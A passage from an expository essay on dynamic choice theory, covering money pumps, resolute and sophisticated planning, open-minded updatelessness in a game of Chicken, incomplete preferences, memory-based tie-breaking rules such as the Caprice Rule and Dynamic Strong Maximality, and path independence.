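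The best reply is that the plan makes the drinker better off by letting the drinker keep A. Without the plan, the drinker would have expected to take B later and would have paid for A−. Gustafsson answers that this benefit was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. At the last offer A− is gone, and the only alternative to A is C, which the drinker prefers.

The dispute is about whether rationality applies to single choices or to whole plans. A drinker who judges each choice separately can predict abandoning the plan, so making one doesn't help. Gustafsson accepts this and blames the drinker's circular preferences. This explanation is harder to accept in the urn case, where the fault would lie in the agent's caution about an unknown mixture, a caution many people share.

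Some defenders avoid the conflict by supposing that adopting a plan changes the agent or what it cares about. Gustafsson rejects each version.

| What adopting the plan does | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| The agent comes to prefer following the plan | If the agent must change its preferences to escape a money pump, the original preferences were at fault |
| The agent becomes unable to depart from the plan | People can still depart from their plans, and a way to remove later options would be an extra option in the tree |
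| The agent gains a second-order preference for steadfastness | This preference should already be part of the agent's overall preferences |
| The agent counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having made a decision is not in itself a reason to keep to it, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost |

Gustafsson also considers commitments that only break ties, which never require an agent to act against a preference.

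### How people choose in a known tree

Many people seem to keep to their plans when they can see the whole problem. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave participants in Rome 27 two-stage problems. In each, the participant divided €40 between left and right. The computer picked a side at random, and the participant divided the money on that side between left and right again. The computer then made a second random pick, and the money on the chosen side became the participant's earnings for that problem. The opening screen showed all the chances, and at the end each participant received the earnings from one problem chosen at random.

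In one problem, the first pick had a 60% chance of being left. The second pick had a 70% chance of being left if the first was left, and a 60% chance if the first was right. Someone who maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to the square root of money, should put €28.60 on left in the first stage. A myopic person with the same utility would treat the first stage as the last and put €27.69 on left.

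Naive, resolute and sophisticated people who maximize expected utility would all make the same choices. Hey and Panaccione therefore assumed that participants might give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility theory allows, and asked which rule best matched each person's choices. They found that most participants were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. These classifications depend on the assumed form of people's preferences, and the differences between the rules can be small in euros.

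In an earlier experiment by Hey and Lotito, by contrast, most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. Caferra, Hey and colleagues later repeated the two-stage design in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, but instead of being told the chances, participants had to guess them from a box of moving coloured squares. A significant proportion still chose consistently over time, and myopic choice was slightly more common when no real money was at stake. Because participants knew that there would be two choices and what each would involve, the results don't show what people do when a choice comes as a surprise.

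### Offers the plan left out

A plan may contain no instruction for an unforeseen offer. In the earlier example, a person has a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning $1 million. Before the draw, a trader offers to change the prize to a coin toss for $3 million, and charges $1 for the change. If the ticket wins, the trader will offer to change the prize back for another dollar, and the person will then prefer the certain million.

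A resolute person who knows about both offers buys the coin toss and later refuses to change back. This avoids a sure loss, because the person might win $3 million. But if the second offer is a surprise, the original plan was to buy the new ticket and included nothing about changing back. If the person then follows their present preference, they pay the second dollar and suffer the same sure loss as a myopic person.

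One remedy is to keep the old plan and refuse everything it does not mention. Another is to ask what plan the agent should have made at the start if it had known about the new offer. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call the first approach closed-minded and the second open-minded. They apply the terms to "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that looks best from some starting point, even if they never adopted it then. Under either approach, the ticket holder refuses the second trade.

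A closed-minded agent can't suffer a sure loss from added offers. It carries out its first plan P₀, which it ranked at least as high as K, the plan to refuse everything. An open-minded agent has a similar guarantee, provided each surprise only adds options:

1. At the start, the agent ranks P₀ at least as high as K.
2. When an unforeseen offer arrives, the agent picks the best plan that fits what it has already done, judged by its original ranking. It can still follow its old plan, so it ranks the new plan at least as high as the old one.
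3. After n surprises it is following Pₙ, and by transitivity it ranks Pₙ at least as high as K. So Pₙ can't be certain to turn out worse than K.

This argument requires that the agent's original ranking stay fixed and that the agent learn nothing from the offers about the value of its old plan. The agent must also be right about what it would have done if earlier chance events had gone differently. If other surprises would have changed its choices in those cases, Pₙ misdescribes its behaviour and the guarantee no longer holds.

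The closed-minded agent doesn't need this last condition, but it misses more gains. If the trader offered to raise the coin-toss prize to $4 million at no cost, a closed-minded ticket holder would refuse the offer, while an open-minded one would accept it.

### A plan built on a mistake

A surprise can also reveal that the plan was bad. Hammond interprets Kramnik's loss to Deep Fritz as an example of sticking to a plan for too long. The final check was mate, but Kramnik's king could have escaped it if it had been one square to the side.

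Kramnik kept rechecking the plan, but he failed because he relied on the same mistaken picture of the game each time. An open-minded agent would do no better until it noticed what was missing.

Macé and colleagues use a version of the game of Chicken in which the agent does notice. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each may swerve or drive on. One driver, Alice, gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her opponent moves first, but can predict perfectly how she would respond to each move. A normal opponent swerves if Alice would drive on regardless, and drives on if she would swerve. A "crazy" opponent always drives on.

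Let c be the probability that the opponent is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if the opponent drives on | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Driving on is the better policy when −10c is greater than −1, that is, when c is below 1/10. Above 1/10, Alice should be ready to swerve.

Now suppose Alice has never thought that an opponent might be crazy. She adopts the policy of always driving on and expects a payoff of 0. Then the other car keeps coming, and she thinks of the possibility for the first time.

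A closed-minded Alice drives on, and they crash if the opponent is crazy. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to a crazy opponent at the start. If she thinks she should have given both types equal probability, always driving on had an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

Macé and colleagues stress that choosing this probability is different from updating on evidence. The oncoming car is strong evidence of a crazy opponent, since a normal one would have swerved if Alice were sure to drive on. But Alice uses this evidence only to add a possibility to her list. She then judges her policies as they stood before the opponent moved.

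Open-mindedness therefore does not answer Gustafsson's objection. If Alice decides that c should have been 0.05, always driving on was worth −0.5, which is better than −1. She would then drive on and accept a certain crash, even though she could still swerve and lose only 1.

What she does depends on c, but reverse Bayesianism doesn't help her choose it. That rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities, and she had considered only one type of opponent, so there are no ratios to preserve.

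### Opponents who enlarge the agent's view on purpose

An opponent who understands open-mindedness can exploit it. Suppose Alice would set c at 0.3 once she thought of crazy opponents, and would therefore swerve. A normal opponent predicts this and so drives on. Seeing the car makes Alice think the opponent may be crazy, so she swerves and gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, this opponent would have swerved and she would have got 0.

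Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if two conditions can hold together:

- The opponent's best policy is to make the agent aware of something new.
- Against that opponent, the best policies by the agent's enlarged view do worse than the policies it would have followed without the new awareness.

No rule can always choose the best policy by the agent's enlarged view and also protect the agent from this kind of exploitation. When the car keeps coming, Alice must swerve or drive on. If c is 0.3, swerving is worth −1 and always driving on is worth −3, so swerving is better by her enlarged view. But if she would swerve, a normal opponent has a reason to drive on. She is protected only if she would drive on even after thinking of crazy opponents.

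The conflict arises because Alice can't tell the two types apart. If she could, she would swerve only for crazy opponents, and normal ones would swerve for her. Her expected payoff would be 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · (−1) = −0.3. There is also no conflict when c is below 1/10, because she would then prefer to drive on under her enlarged view as well.

Macé and colleagues consider a rule that is open-minded except where revising the policy would make the agent exploitable. In this game the exception applies, so Alice drives on, and her expected loss is 3 instead of 1. They think this rule gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and they prefer to choose the policy that is best by the enlarged view.

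Alice's exploitation is not a sure loss. Swerving leaves her 1 worse off than the other policy if the opponent is normal, but 9 better off if the opponent is crazy, and she can't tell which opponent she faces. The opponent also knew of a possibility she had never considered, so the case does not meet Gustafsson's requirement that the exploiter know no more than the agent.

Alice would have done no better against the normal opponent if she had known about crazy opponents from the start and set c at 0.3. She would still have been ready to swerve, and the normal opponent would still have driven on. Alice had been better off not knowing, much as the coffee drinker avoided paying for A− when the later offers came as a surprise.

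### The debate over revising commitments

A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way to revoke a commitment gives up value. The reply was that an open-minded agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. Whether the agent loses value depends on the starting view used to calculate it. Being ready to swerve lowers Alice's payoff from 0 to −1 under her original view, which contained only normal opponents, but raises her expected payoff from −3 to −1 under her enlarged view with c at 0.3.

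Macé and colleagues began this work because they worry that advanced AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, without first thinking of much that matters. But the researchers still see reasons an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Revising may take too much computation, or the agent may expect to acquire beliefs it does not now endorse. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective threat.

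*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) supports the open-minded approach. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses the policy that looks best before the evidence comes in. Demski starts with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. In the usual version, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks you for $100. After heads, it pays you $10,000 only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950.

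In the repeated version, the predictor keeps returning to the same person about the same coin toss. If the terms are the same each time, paying always looks good when judged from before the toss. After 50 requests, the person has paid $5,000 over a coin they have long known landed tails. Someone who never expected the predictor to return has reason to ask whether their original view of it was incomplete, though a closed-minded person never does.

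Martín Soto is more sceptical in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Soto agrees that updatelessness is right for an agent that only wants to maximize expected value by its original beliefs, but thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments because those beliefs may be wrong. Soto also finds no convincing argument that highly capable agents would arrive at beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that let them cooperate well. In Chicken, two drivers who have each committed to driving on will crash, and neither gains by having committed first.

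Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to explore which partial commitments hold up best. On this view, the trade-off between keeping a commitment and using new information remains.

### Leaving part of the plan open

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people's plans are normally partial. Someone may decide in March to attend a wedding in June and leave the choice of train and hotel for later. The decision already rules out a trip abroad that weekend, and the person does not reconsider it without a reason.

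Partial plans suit agents that expect surprises, but their protection against a sure loss depends on which choices they settle. If the ticket holder has decided only to buy the coin-toss ticket, paying to change it back later is consistent with the plan, and the ticket holder suffers the sure loss. If the ticket holder has decided to keep that ticket until the coin toss, the plan rules out the second trade. Hammond's method for growing trees leaves even more open, since the agent commits only to its next move.

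Some agents have good reason not to settle everything in advance. *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) gives the example of Hal, who wants a new phone in six months. His mother Avril will buy it for him, and he must give her instructions today. If Hal is uncertain only about the prices, he can tell her which phone to buy at each set of prices. But he may also suspect that he will hear of a phone he doesn't yet know about, and he can't name that phone in his instructions.

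Piermont calls a plan acceptable if Hal knows now that, when the time comes, he will not know of any phone he prefers to the one the plan assigns. With a finite number of possible situations, Piermont proves the following:

- If Hal is aware of every option, some conditional plan is acceptable.
- If Hal is not aware of every option, there may be no acceptable plan.
- If no plan is acceptable to Hal, he knows that there may be something he is unaware of.

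The first result holds because a fully aware person can include anything they expect to learn as a condition in the plan. If someone pays to wait even when they could commit to any conditional plan, uncertainty alone can't explain the choice, and it is a sign that they suspect there are possibilities they are unaware of. Hal may refuse to commit even if he already knows every phone that will be on sale, because he isn't sure that he does.

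Piermont also describes how to measure this reluctance without mentioning anything Hal has not thought of. Hal writes his best plan and states the smallest payment for which he would commit to it, which would be zero if he were fully aware. The experimenter then draws an amount at random. If Hal asked for $30 and the draw is $45, he receives $45 and must follow the plan. If the draw is $20, he gets nothing and stays free to choose later. Since Hal's answer does not change the amount he would receive, he has no reason to misstate it.

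Piermont's plans must specify which option to take in each situation, but everyday instructions can be less specific. For example, "Buy the best-reviewed phone under $600" covers phones Hal has never heard of, but it works only if the reviews match what he would want.

A partial agreement can also be better for both sides than a complete one. Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program. The best language is C++ in one situation and Haskell, which Hal has never heard of, in the other. Avril fears that if she mentions Haskell, Hal will realize how much else he may not know and expect more from working on his own app. Piermont works through a contract problem of this kind in which the employer thinks the two situations are equally likely.

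| The employer's offer | Employer's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| A complete contract without the unfamiliar option | 3 |
| A complete contract that mentions it, plus the extra pay the worker now demands | 2.5 |
| A contract that leaves the second situation open until it arises | 4 |

The open contract also gives the worker a payoff of 5 instead of 4 in the second situation and the same payoff in the first. Piermont notes that a blank in the contract might itself make the worker suspicious, an effect this example leaves out.

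Hal loses little by waiting, because the phones do not depend on what he decides today. Alice has more to lose, because her opponent responds to what she is going to do. If she does not decide in advance what to do if the other car keeps coming, she will swerve to avoid the crash when it does. A normal opponent predicts this and drives on, just as if she had planned to swerve from the start.

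## Incomplete preferences and rules that remember past offers

Hal delayed his decision because he might not know every phone on sale. An agent with preferential gaps may know every option and still find that its preferences don't determine which to choose. It also lacks the protection that a myopic agent with complete, transitive preferences has, because it can move between options it has not ranked against each other, and two such moves may leave it with less than it had.

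### The holiday puzzle

In Hedden's puzzle, one box holds safari tickets and another holds scuba tickets. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one box home. In the original version, you know about both choices from the start. If you could choose either holiday with or without the $50, you would never choose one without the money. But if you put the money with the safari tickets on Monday, Tuesday's choice is between the safari with $50 and scuba without it, and you prefer neither to the other.

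Seamus Bradley (a different philosopher from Richard Bradley, who devised the example of the teacher) traces the puzzle to three claims that can't all be true:

- Preferences can have gaps.
- You may choose an option whenever you prefer no other available option to it.
- After putting the money with the safari, it is irrational to take the scuba tickets.

As Bradley reads the debate, Elga and Peterson reject the first claim, and Hedden rejects the third. Bradley rejects the second.

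To show what causes the problem, Bradley considers the complete rankings that agree with every preference you have. There are four, leaving ties aside and assuming that the money does not change how the holidays compare.

| Complete ranking, best first | Where to put the money on Monday | What to take on Tuesday if the money is with the safari |
|---|---|---|
| Scuba + $50, safari + $50, scuba, safari | With scuba | Safari + $50 |
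| Scuba + $50, scuba, safari + $50, safari | With scuba | Scuba |
| Safari + $50, scuba + $50, safari, scuba | With the safari | Safari + $50 |
| Safari + $50, safari, scuba + $50, scuba | With the safari | Safari + $50 |

On Monday, scuba without the money is below scuba with it on all four rankings, so a plan that ends in plain scuba isn't best on any of them. On Tuesday, the top option on the second ranking is gone, and plain scuba is the best one left. But someone with the second ranking would have put the money with the scuba tickets. Each of your two choices therefore fits some ranking, but no single ranking fits both.

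### A worse option after a swap

Suppose Kay compares the beach and the painting course on two scales. The course is as good as five days at the beach on one scale and twenty days on the other. She prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well on both scales and better on at least one. So she ranks the course above five days at the beach and below twenty, but has no ranking between it and six to nineteen days.

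In the souring case, an agent holds A, swaps it for B, which is unranked against A, and can then swap B for A−, a worse version of A. Kay does this when she gives up seven days for the course and then the course for six days. She loses only one day, but the friend can repeat the pair of swaps. If Kay starts with nineteen days and accepts every swap her preferences permit, the friend can bring her down to six days in 26 swaps. The loss stops there because she would refuse to trade the course for five days.

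Kay can prevent all of this with a memory rule: never take anything you rank below something you have already given up or refused. She also accepts anything she strictly prefers to what she holds. If her preferences are transitive and stay the same, and no chance events intervene, the rule protects her whatever offers come:

1. At the start she has turned nothing down, so nothing on her list of lost options ranks above what she holds.
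2. Suppose this is still true when she holds h, and someone offers y.
3. If she accepts y, then h joins the list. She would not have accepted y if h or anything else on the list ranked above it, so the statement remains true.
4. If she refuses y, then y joins the list. She refuses only things she does not prefer to h, so the statement again remains true.
5. The rule never makes her refuse an improvement. Suppose she prefers y to h, but some r on the list ranks above y. By transitivity, r would rank above h, which contradicts step 2.

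After any finite number of offers, she therefore holds something that ranks below nothing she has held or refused.

### A better option behind a swap

In the sweetening case, the agent holds A and can reach A+, a better version of A, only by first accepting B. For example, Kay has seven days at the beach and can swap them for a course, which her friend would then take in exchange for ten days at the beach. If Kay knows about her friend's offer, she can compare all three outcomes and reject any plan that leaves her with seven days. She then takes the course and may either keep it or swap it for the ten days.

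If she doesn't know, the memory rule can't help her. When the friend offers the course, she has turned nothing down, and her preferences allow her to keep her seven days. Nobody offers her the ten-day holiday, so it never appears on her list.

A complete ranking would not supply the missing information either, and whether it led Kay to the ten days would depend on where it placed the course. If she dropped her second scale and counted the course as worth exactly five days, she would have to refuse it and would certainly miss the ten days. If she counted it as worth eight days, she would accept it and then take the ten. If she counted it as worth exactly seven, she might accept or refuse it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes its comparison with this last case.

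| Kay's policy | Six days follow the course | Ten days follow the course |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every swap her preferences permit | Ends with six days | Ends with ten days |
| Swap only for something she prefers | Keeps seven days | Keeps seven days and misses ten |
| Follow the memory rule without foresight | Ends with seven days or the course | May keep seven days and miss ten |
| Know all the offers and compare plans | Ends with seven days or the course | Ends with ten days or the course |

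### The Caprice Rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed building preferential gaps into AI systems so that they accept being shut down, defends a rule for agents like Kay. Its name comes from Brian Weatherson's work on choice with imprecise probabilities. Suppose the agent has several utility functions u₁ to uₙ, as Kay has two scales. The Caprice Rule forbids a series of trades that ends in X if another available series ends in some Y for which

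uᵢ(Y) ≥ uᵢ(X) for every i, and uᵢ(Y) > uᵢ(X) for at least one i.

The agent may choose freely among the remaining series. In the holiday puzzle, the rule excludes putting the money in one box and taking the other, because another series ends with the same holiday plus $50.

This form of the rule requires the agent to know which series are available. Thornley also gives a version for an agent that meets its choices one at a time. Under that version, the agent will not settle on any option it ranks below one it previously turned down. This is the memory rule that protects Kay from the six-day holiday.

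### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule is related to the Caprice Rule but is more formal. It starts from strong maximality, a test for a single choice that Richard Bradley devised for agents whose preferences need not be transitive. The agent first removes every option that ranks below another available option. It then removes any option it considers exactly as good as one it has already removed, and repeats this step until it finds no more to remove.

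Suppose a teacher with one prize to give ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but has not ranked Ann against Carol. One test removes Bob because Ann ranks above him, and Carol because she ranks equal to Bob, so only Ann remains. The usual test, maximality, removes only Bob, leaving Ann and Carol. The two tests always agree when preferences are transitive.

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this test to plans and adds a tie-breaker. A plan p is permissible at a choice point if

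- (a) p passes the test among the plans still open to the agent, and
- (b) no other plan that passes (a) also passed the test at the start of the tree when p did not.

When Kay holds the course and considers the six days, both options pass (a), since she ranks neither above the other. At the start, however, the course passed and the six days failed, because seven days were available. Condition (b) therefore excludes the six days. It excludes plain scuba on Tuesday in the holiday puzzle in the same way.

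Condition (b) is used only to choose between plans that satisfy (a), so it never requires the agent to act against its current preferences. This distinguishes the rule from resolute choice, which may require the coffee drinker to refuse a cup they would rather have.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves several propositions about agents that use this rule in a known tree. For naive choice, and for sophisticated choice with chance points, it proves that the plans the agent considers permissible later are exactly the continuations of plans it considered permissible at the start. For sophisticated choice without chance points, it proves only that the agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome.

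| How the agent chooses | Tree | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | No chance points | Suzumura-consistent preferences |
| Naive | Chance points | Stable preferences, and chances that don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | No chance points | Suzumura-consistent preferences |
| Sophisticated | Chance points | Stable preferences |

Where there are chance points, Petersen also assumes that the agent values a plan by averaging over its branches. Under these assumptions, the agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain among the plans it can carry out. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute choice, since a resolute agent carries out a plan that passed the test at the start.

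Backward induction would not be enough without the tie-breaker. A sophisticated agent that looks only at the last choice point compares the course with six days and finds both acceptable. If it also considers the seven days, the course is still acceptable but the six days are not. Condition (b) includes this lost option in the comparison.

### When the tree grows

Condition (b) refers to the tree the agent saw at the start, which does not contain unforeseen offers. Petersen therefore proposes a global form of the rule. When the tree grows, the agent attaches the new part at the point it has reached and imagines facing this enlarged tree from the beginning. A plan is permissible if

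- (i) it passes the test among the plans now available, and
- (ii) no other plan that passes (i) also passes the test in the enlarged tree when this plan does not.

Suppose Kay took the course without expecting another offer, and the friend then proposes six days. Her enlarged tree contains seven days, the course and six days. The course passes the test in this tree but six days does not, so she must keep the course. She still doesn't prefer it to six days, which raises the worry that enough surprises would lead her to act as though her preferences had no gaps.

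The enlarged tree does not include any surprises that would have followed the options she declined. If she had kept her seven days, she would not have to consider what might have followed the course.

An agent that follows the global rule always passes Petersen's test for loss under awareness growth. If the agent can still reach an outcome that nothing in the enlarged tree beats, that outcome satisfies both (i) and (ii), and (ii) then rules out every reachable outcome that something in the tree beats.

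Passing this test is worth less if the agent's preferences are intransitive. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains why with an example structured like this one. A woman looking for a flat prefers one by the canal to an attic, and prefers the attic to a basement, but has not ranked the canal flat against the basement. Her preferences are Suzumura consistent. At first she knows only about the canal flat and the basement, so she may choose either, and she takes the basement. By the time the attic becomes available, the canal flat is gone.

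If she moves to the attic, she ends up with a flat she ranks below one she could have had. If she stays in the basement, she turns down a flat she prefers. She passes Petersen's test because she can no longer reach the canal flat, the only one that no other flat beats. But if her preferences were transitive, she would have ranked the canal flat above the basement and never taken the basement. Petersen therefore requires transitivity when new outcomes can appear. Step 5 of the argument for the memory rule relied on the same requirement.

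Petersen keeps this requirement in a later article in *Theory and Decision*, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the article characterizes the most permissive rule of a certain kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

Petersen's results on growing trees also exclude chance points. Chance complicates what an agent should remember. Suppose Kay refuses to swap her seven days for a raffle ticket with an even chance of twelve days or nothing, and the ticket then wins. If her list of lost options included the twelve days, the seven days she kept would rank below something on it. She should instead list the ticket as she saw it when she refused it. In a known tree, Petersen's rule does this by comparing whole plans from the start. Petersen expects the main conclusions to hold when surprises and chance events occur together,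 but has not proved this.

### Rational picking

Seamus Bradley reaches a similar result by separating choosing from picking, a distinction drawn by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. A shopper facing two identical cans of soup has no reason to choose one over the other, but still has to pick one.

In Bradley's account, preferences govern choice through three principles:

- If you prefer an option to every other, you must take it.
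- If you rank an option at least as high as every other, you may take it.
- If you prefer some other available option, you may not take it.

These principles leave one kind of option undecided. On Tuesday, you don't prefer any option to plain scuba, but you don't rank plain scuba at least as high as the safari with $50 either. For such options, Bradley adds a rule called Dynamically Coherent Rational Picking. Under this rule, you favour the option that fits your earlier choices, if there is one. Putting the money with the safari commits you to taking the safari. You don't need to have made a plan or even noticed the commitment, so the rule can also apply when Tuesday's choice is a surprise.

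The rule draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that earlier choices constrain what you may do with options on a par. Sarah Moss and J. R. G. Williams have developed views that go further, on which making a decision involves settling on one of the complete rankings, or coming to believe that the chosen option was best. On these views, after putting the money with the safari, you would prefer the safari with $50 to scuba. Bradley thinks this requires too large a change of mind.

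Bradley also objects that such views exclude sensible compromises. Suppose Kay can have ten days at the beach, the course, or a trip that combines some of each. On her first scale, the trip is worth nine days and the course five. On her second scale, the trip is worth nineteen and the course twenty. The trip comes second on both scales, so Kay could never choose it by adopting one of them. But she doesn't prefer either alternative to the trip, and both the Caprice Rule and Petersen's rule let her take it.

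Bradley's argument that rational picking prevents losses is less complete than Petersen's. Bradley assumes that your preferences stay the same and that each complete ranking is consistent over time. If one of the rankings supports a whole series of choices, it supports every choice in the series, so you can always pick in a way that completes the series. The argument covers the holiday puzzle, where every option worth having comes first on some ranking. It does not cover compromises such as Kay's combined trip, and Bradley leaves a general proof to later work.

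| | Caprice Rule | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Rational picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent compares | The results of whole series of trades, or an offer and what it has turned down | Plans as they stand now, then as they stood at the start | Present options, then their fit with earlier choices |
| When memory opposes a present preference | The version based on past refusals follows memory | The agent follows its preference | The agent follows its preference |
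| Standing of the excluded option | Forbidden | Forbidden | Disfavoured, to a degree Bradley leaves open |
| Support for the guarantee | The five-step argument, for transitive preferences without chance events | Formal propositions | An informal argument for a limited class of cases |

The second row makes no difference while preferences are transitive and stable, because memory then never opposes a present preference.

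### Should the past matter?

All three rules favour the safari for someone who put the $50 there on Monday, but they allow someone who found it there to take either box. Elga's objection to treating Sally's two cases differently applies here too, and it again relies on separability.

Bradley argues that taking scuba after putting the money elsewhere differs from simply taking scuba only in its history, and that a difference in history gives nobody a reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Bradley therefore rejects the answer that the two are different options.

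Hedden supports separability with the more general principle that what it is rational to do depends only on one's present mental state. A memory rule can satisfy that principle, since Kay's memory of what she gave up is part of her present mental state. If she had forgotten the seven days, the rule would not require her to take them into account. The rule conflicts only with the stronger view that nothing in her mental state matters except her present preferences.

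Bradley replies that separability applies to choosing but not to picking. This concedes part of Elga's point, since the past still affects what a rational person does on Tuesday. But it does so only when the person's present preferences don't decide between the options, and then something else has to. The person might toss a coin or take the nearer box. Using memory instead is no worse by their own preferences, and it prevents a loss that the coin toss might cause.

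*Money-Pump Arguments* treats a lost opportunity as a sunk cost, and so as no reason to keep to a plan. This is a strong objection to resolute choice, which can require an agent to pass up something it prefers, but it has less force against a tie-breaker. Kay gives up nothing she prefers when she keeps the course, unlike someone who would rather leave a bad film but stays because they paid for the ticket.

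### Is the loss irrational at all?

Hedden and Ryan Doody accept that you may take plain scuba on Tuesday. On this view, each choice was permissible when you made it, and neither is irrational just because the two turn out badly together.

Bradley answers that people who choose in line with their earlier choices never pass up free money in problems like this one, while people who disregard their earlier choices sometimes do. That gives you a reason to adopt the policy, but you might still ask why you should follow it on a particular occasion. Bradley compares the policy to regular exercise, which is a habit worth having even though there may be no strong reason to exercise today. In the holiday puzzle, you also have no preference against following the policy.

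Someone who shares Hedden's view could accept all this and still deny that a single lapse is irrational. Bradley nearly agrees, and allows that commitments may weaken over time or give way to a change of heart. They would then disagree mainly about whom to blame. On both views, an agent deciding how to handle future offers has the same reason to adopt the policy, since without it Kay could lose thirteen of her nineteen days.

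### How much must the agent remember?

The memory rule would be hard to follow if Kay had to remember every offer she had refused. If her preferences are transitive, she can forget most of them. For example, if she has turned down both nine days and seven days at the beach, she needs to remember only the nine, because anything that ranks below seven days also ranks below nine. In general, she needs to remember only the refused offers that don't rank below any other refused offer.

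With any number of beach holidays and one painting course, the list of options to remember has at most two items. The list grows when an agent has many kinds of option that it can't rank against each other. An agent that has turned down a hundred options, none of which it can rank against another, has to remember all of them to be fully protected.

A trader can exploit someone with partial memory. Suppose Kay remembers only the last thing she gave up, and she also can't rank a sailing trip against either the course or the beach holidays. She swaps seven days for the course, the course for the sailing trip, and the sailing trip for six days. At the last swap she remembers only the course, which she does not rank above six days, so she accepts. If she could remember two items, the trader would need one more unranked option to put between the seven days and the six.

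### Gaps that come from suspecting one's own ignorance

The gap in Kay's preferences comes from caring about two different things. In Edi Karni's *Awareness of Unawareness Begets Indecisiveness*, even an agent with a single clear scale may have gaps, because it can't give "none of the above" the definite utility that Karni and Vierø had assumed.

Suppose a patient is choosing between two medicines. Success is worth 10 to the patient, failure is worth 0, and an effect that nobody has yet described is worth an unknown number g.

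| Medicine | Chance of success | Chance of an undescribed effect | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 70% | 2% | 7 + 0.02g |
| New | 80% | 10% | 8 + 0.1g |

The new medicine is better if g is above −12.5. A patient who finds every value from −20 to 5 reasonable can't rank the two. If the established medicine came with a check-up worth 0.1, the threshold would move only to −11.25, so the patient still couldn't rank them. This is a preferential gap, although the patient can compare success with failure.

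The patient can therefore suffer the same kind of loss as Kay. They might swap the established medicine with the check-up for the new one, and then swap that for the established medicine without the check-up. Remembering the check-up prevents this, but being decisive about every consequence they can describe does not.

Such gaps can close when the agent learns more. Suppose the patient keeps the established medicine and the check-up, and researchers then find that the undescribed effect of both medicines is a mild rash, worth −2. If nothing else is unknown, the new medicine is worth 7.8 and the established one with its check-up is worth 7.06. The patient now prefers the new medicine, but the clinic has stopped offering it.

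The clinic then adds a second check-up, which raises the established medicine to 7.16. Under a strict memory rule, the patient must refuse it because 7.16 is still below the medicine they turned down, even though keeping what they have is worse. Under condition (i) of Petersen's global rule, the patient accepts the second check-up because they now prefer the established medicine with it. However, Petersen's propositions about chance events assume that preferences stay the same, so they don't cover this patient.

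## When the number and order of choices are unknown

Kay's memory rule protects her in whatever order the offers arrive. Without a memory, whether she can lose may depend on the order alone.

Suppose she has seven days at the beach, forgets whatever she gives up or refuses, and may accept any swap her preferences permit. Her friend will separately offer her the painting course and six days at the beach, each in exchange for whatever she holds at the time. If the course comes first, she can take it and then trade it for the six days. If the six days come first, she compares them with her seven and refuses. When her friend then offers the course, she either takes it or keeps her seven days. The same two offers can therefore leave her with one less day at the beach only if the course comes first.

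Suppose she starts with nineteen days, and the friend shuffles four offers: the course and beach holidays of eighteen, seventeen and sixteen days. She refuses every shorter beach holiday until she has taken the course, and after that she may accept any of them. She is sure to avoid a loss only if the course comes last, so three quarters of the orders permit a loss. With k shorter holidays and one course, the share of orders that permit a loss is k/(k + 1).

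If a myopic agent has complete, transitive preferences and can accept any offer whatever it holds, it ends with something it ranks at least as high as everything it was offered, regardless of the order. The order can still make it miss a gain when an offer requires a particular item in exchange. Suppose a traveller holds seven days at the beach, prefers the course to those seven days, and prefers ten days at the beach to the course. If someone first offers the course for the seven days and then ten days for the course, the traveller gets the ten days. If the offers come in the reverse order, the traveller has no course to trade when the ten days are on offer.

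### Path independence

In 1973 the economist Charles Plott proposed a condition under which the order of comparison makes no difference. Let C(A) be the set of options that an agent would be willing to take from a set A. The agent's choices are path independent if, for any sets A and B,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

The agent can divide the options into two groups, draw up a shortlist from each, and choose from the combined shortlists. The result is the same as if it had chosen from all the options at once.

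The woman looking for a flat violates this condition. She prefers the canal flat to the attic and the attic to the basement, but has not ranked the canal flat against the basement. Of the three, only the canal flat has nothing ranked above it. But if she compares the canal flat with the attic first, she eliminates the attic. The basement then remains, because the attic was the only flat she ranked above it.

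Kay's preferences are transitive, and her choices satisfy the condition however she groups her options.

| First group | Its shortlist | Second group | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days, six days | Seven days | Course | Seven days or the course |
| Course, six days | Course, six days | Seven days | Seven days or the course |
| Seven days, course | Seven days, course | Six days | Seven days or the course |

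Yet Kay can lose a day by swapping. In the last row, she first considers seven days and the course, and puts both on her shortlist. When six days becomes available, she rules it out because seven days is still on the list. With swapping, she can hold only one option at a time, and if she holds the course, she has nothing that she ranks above six days.

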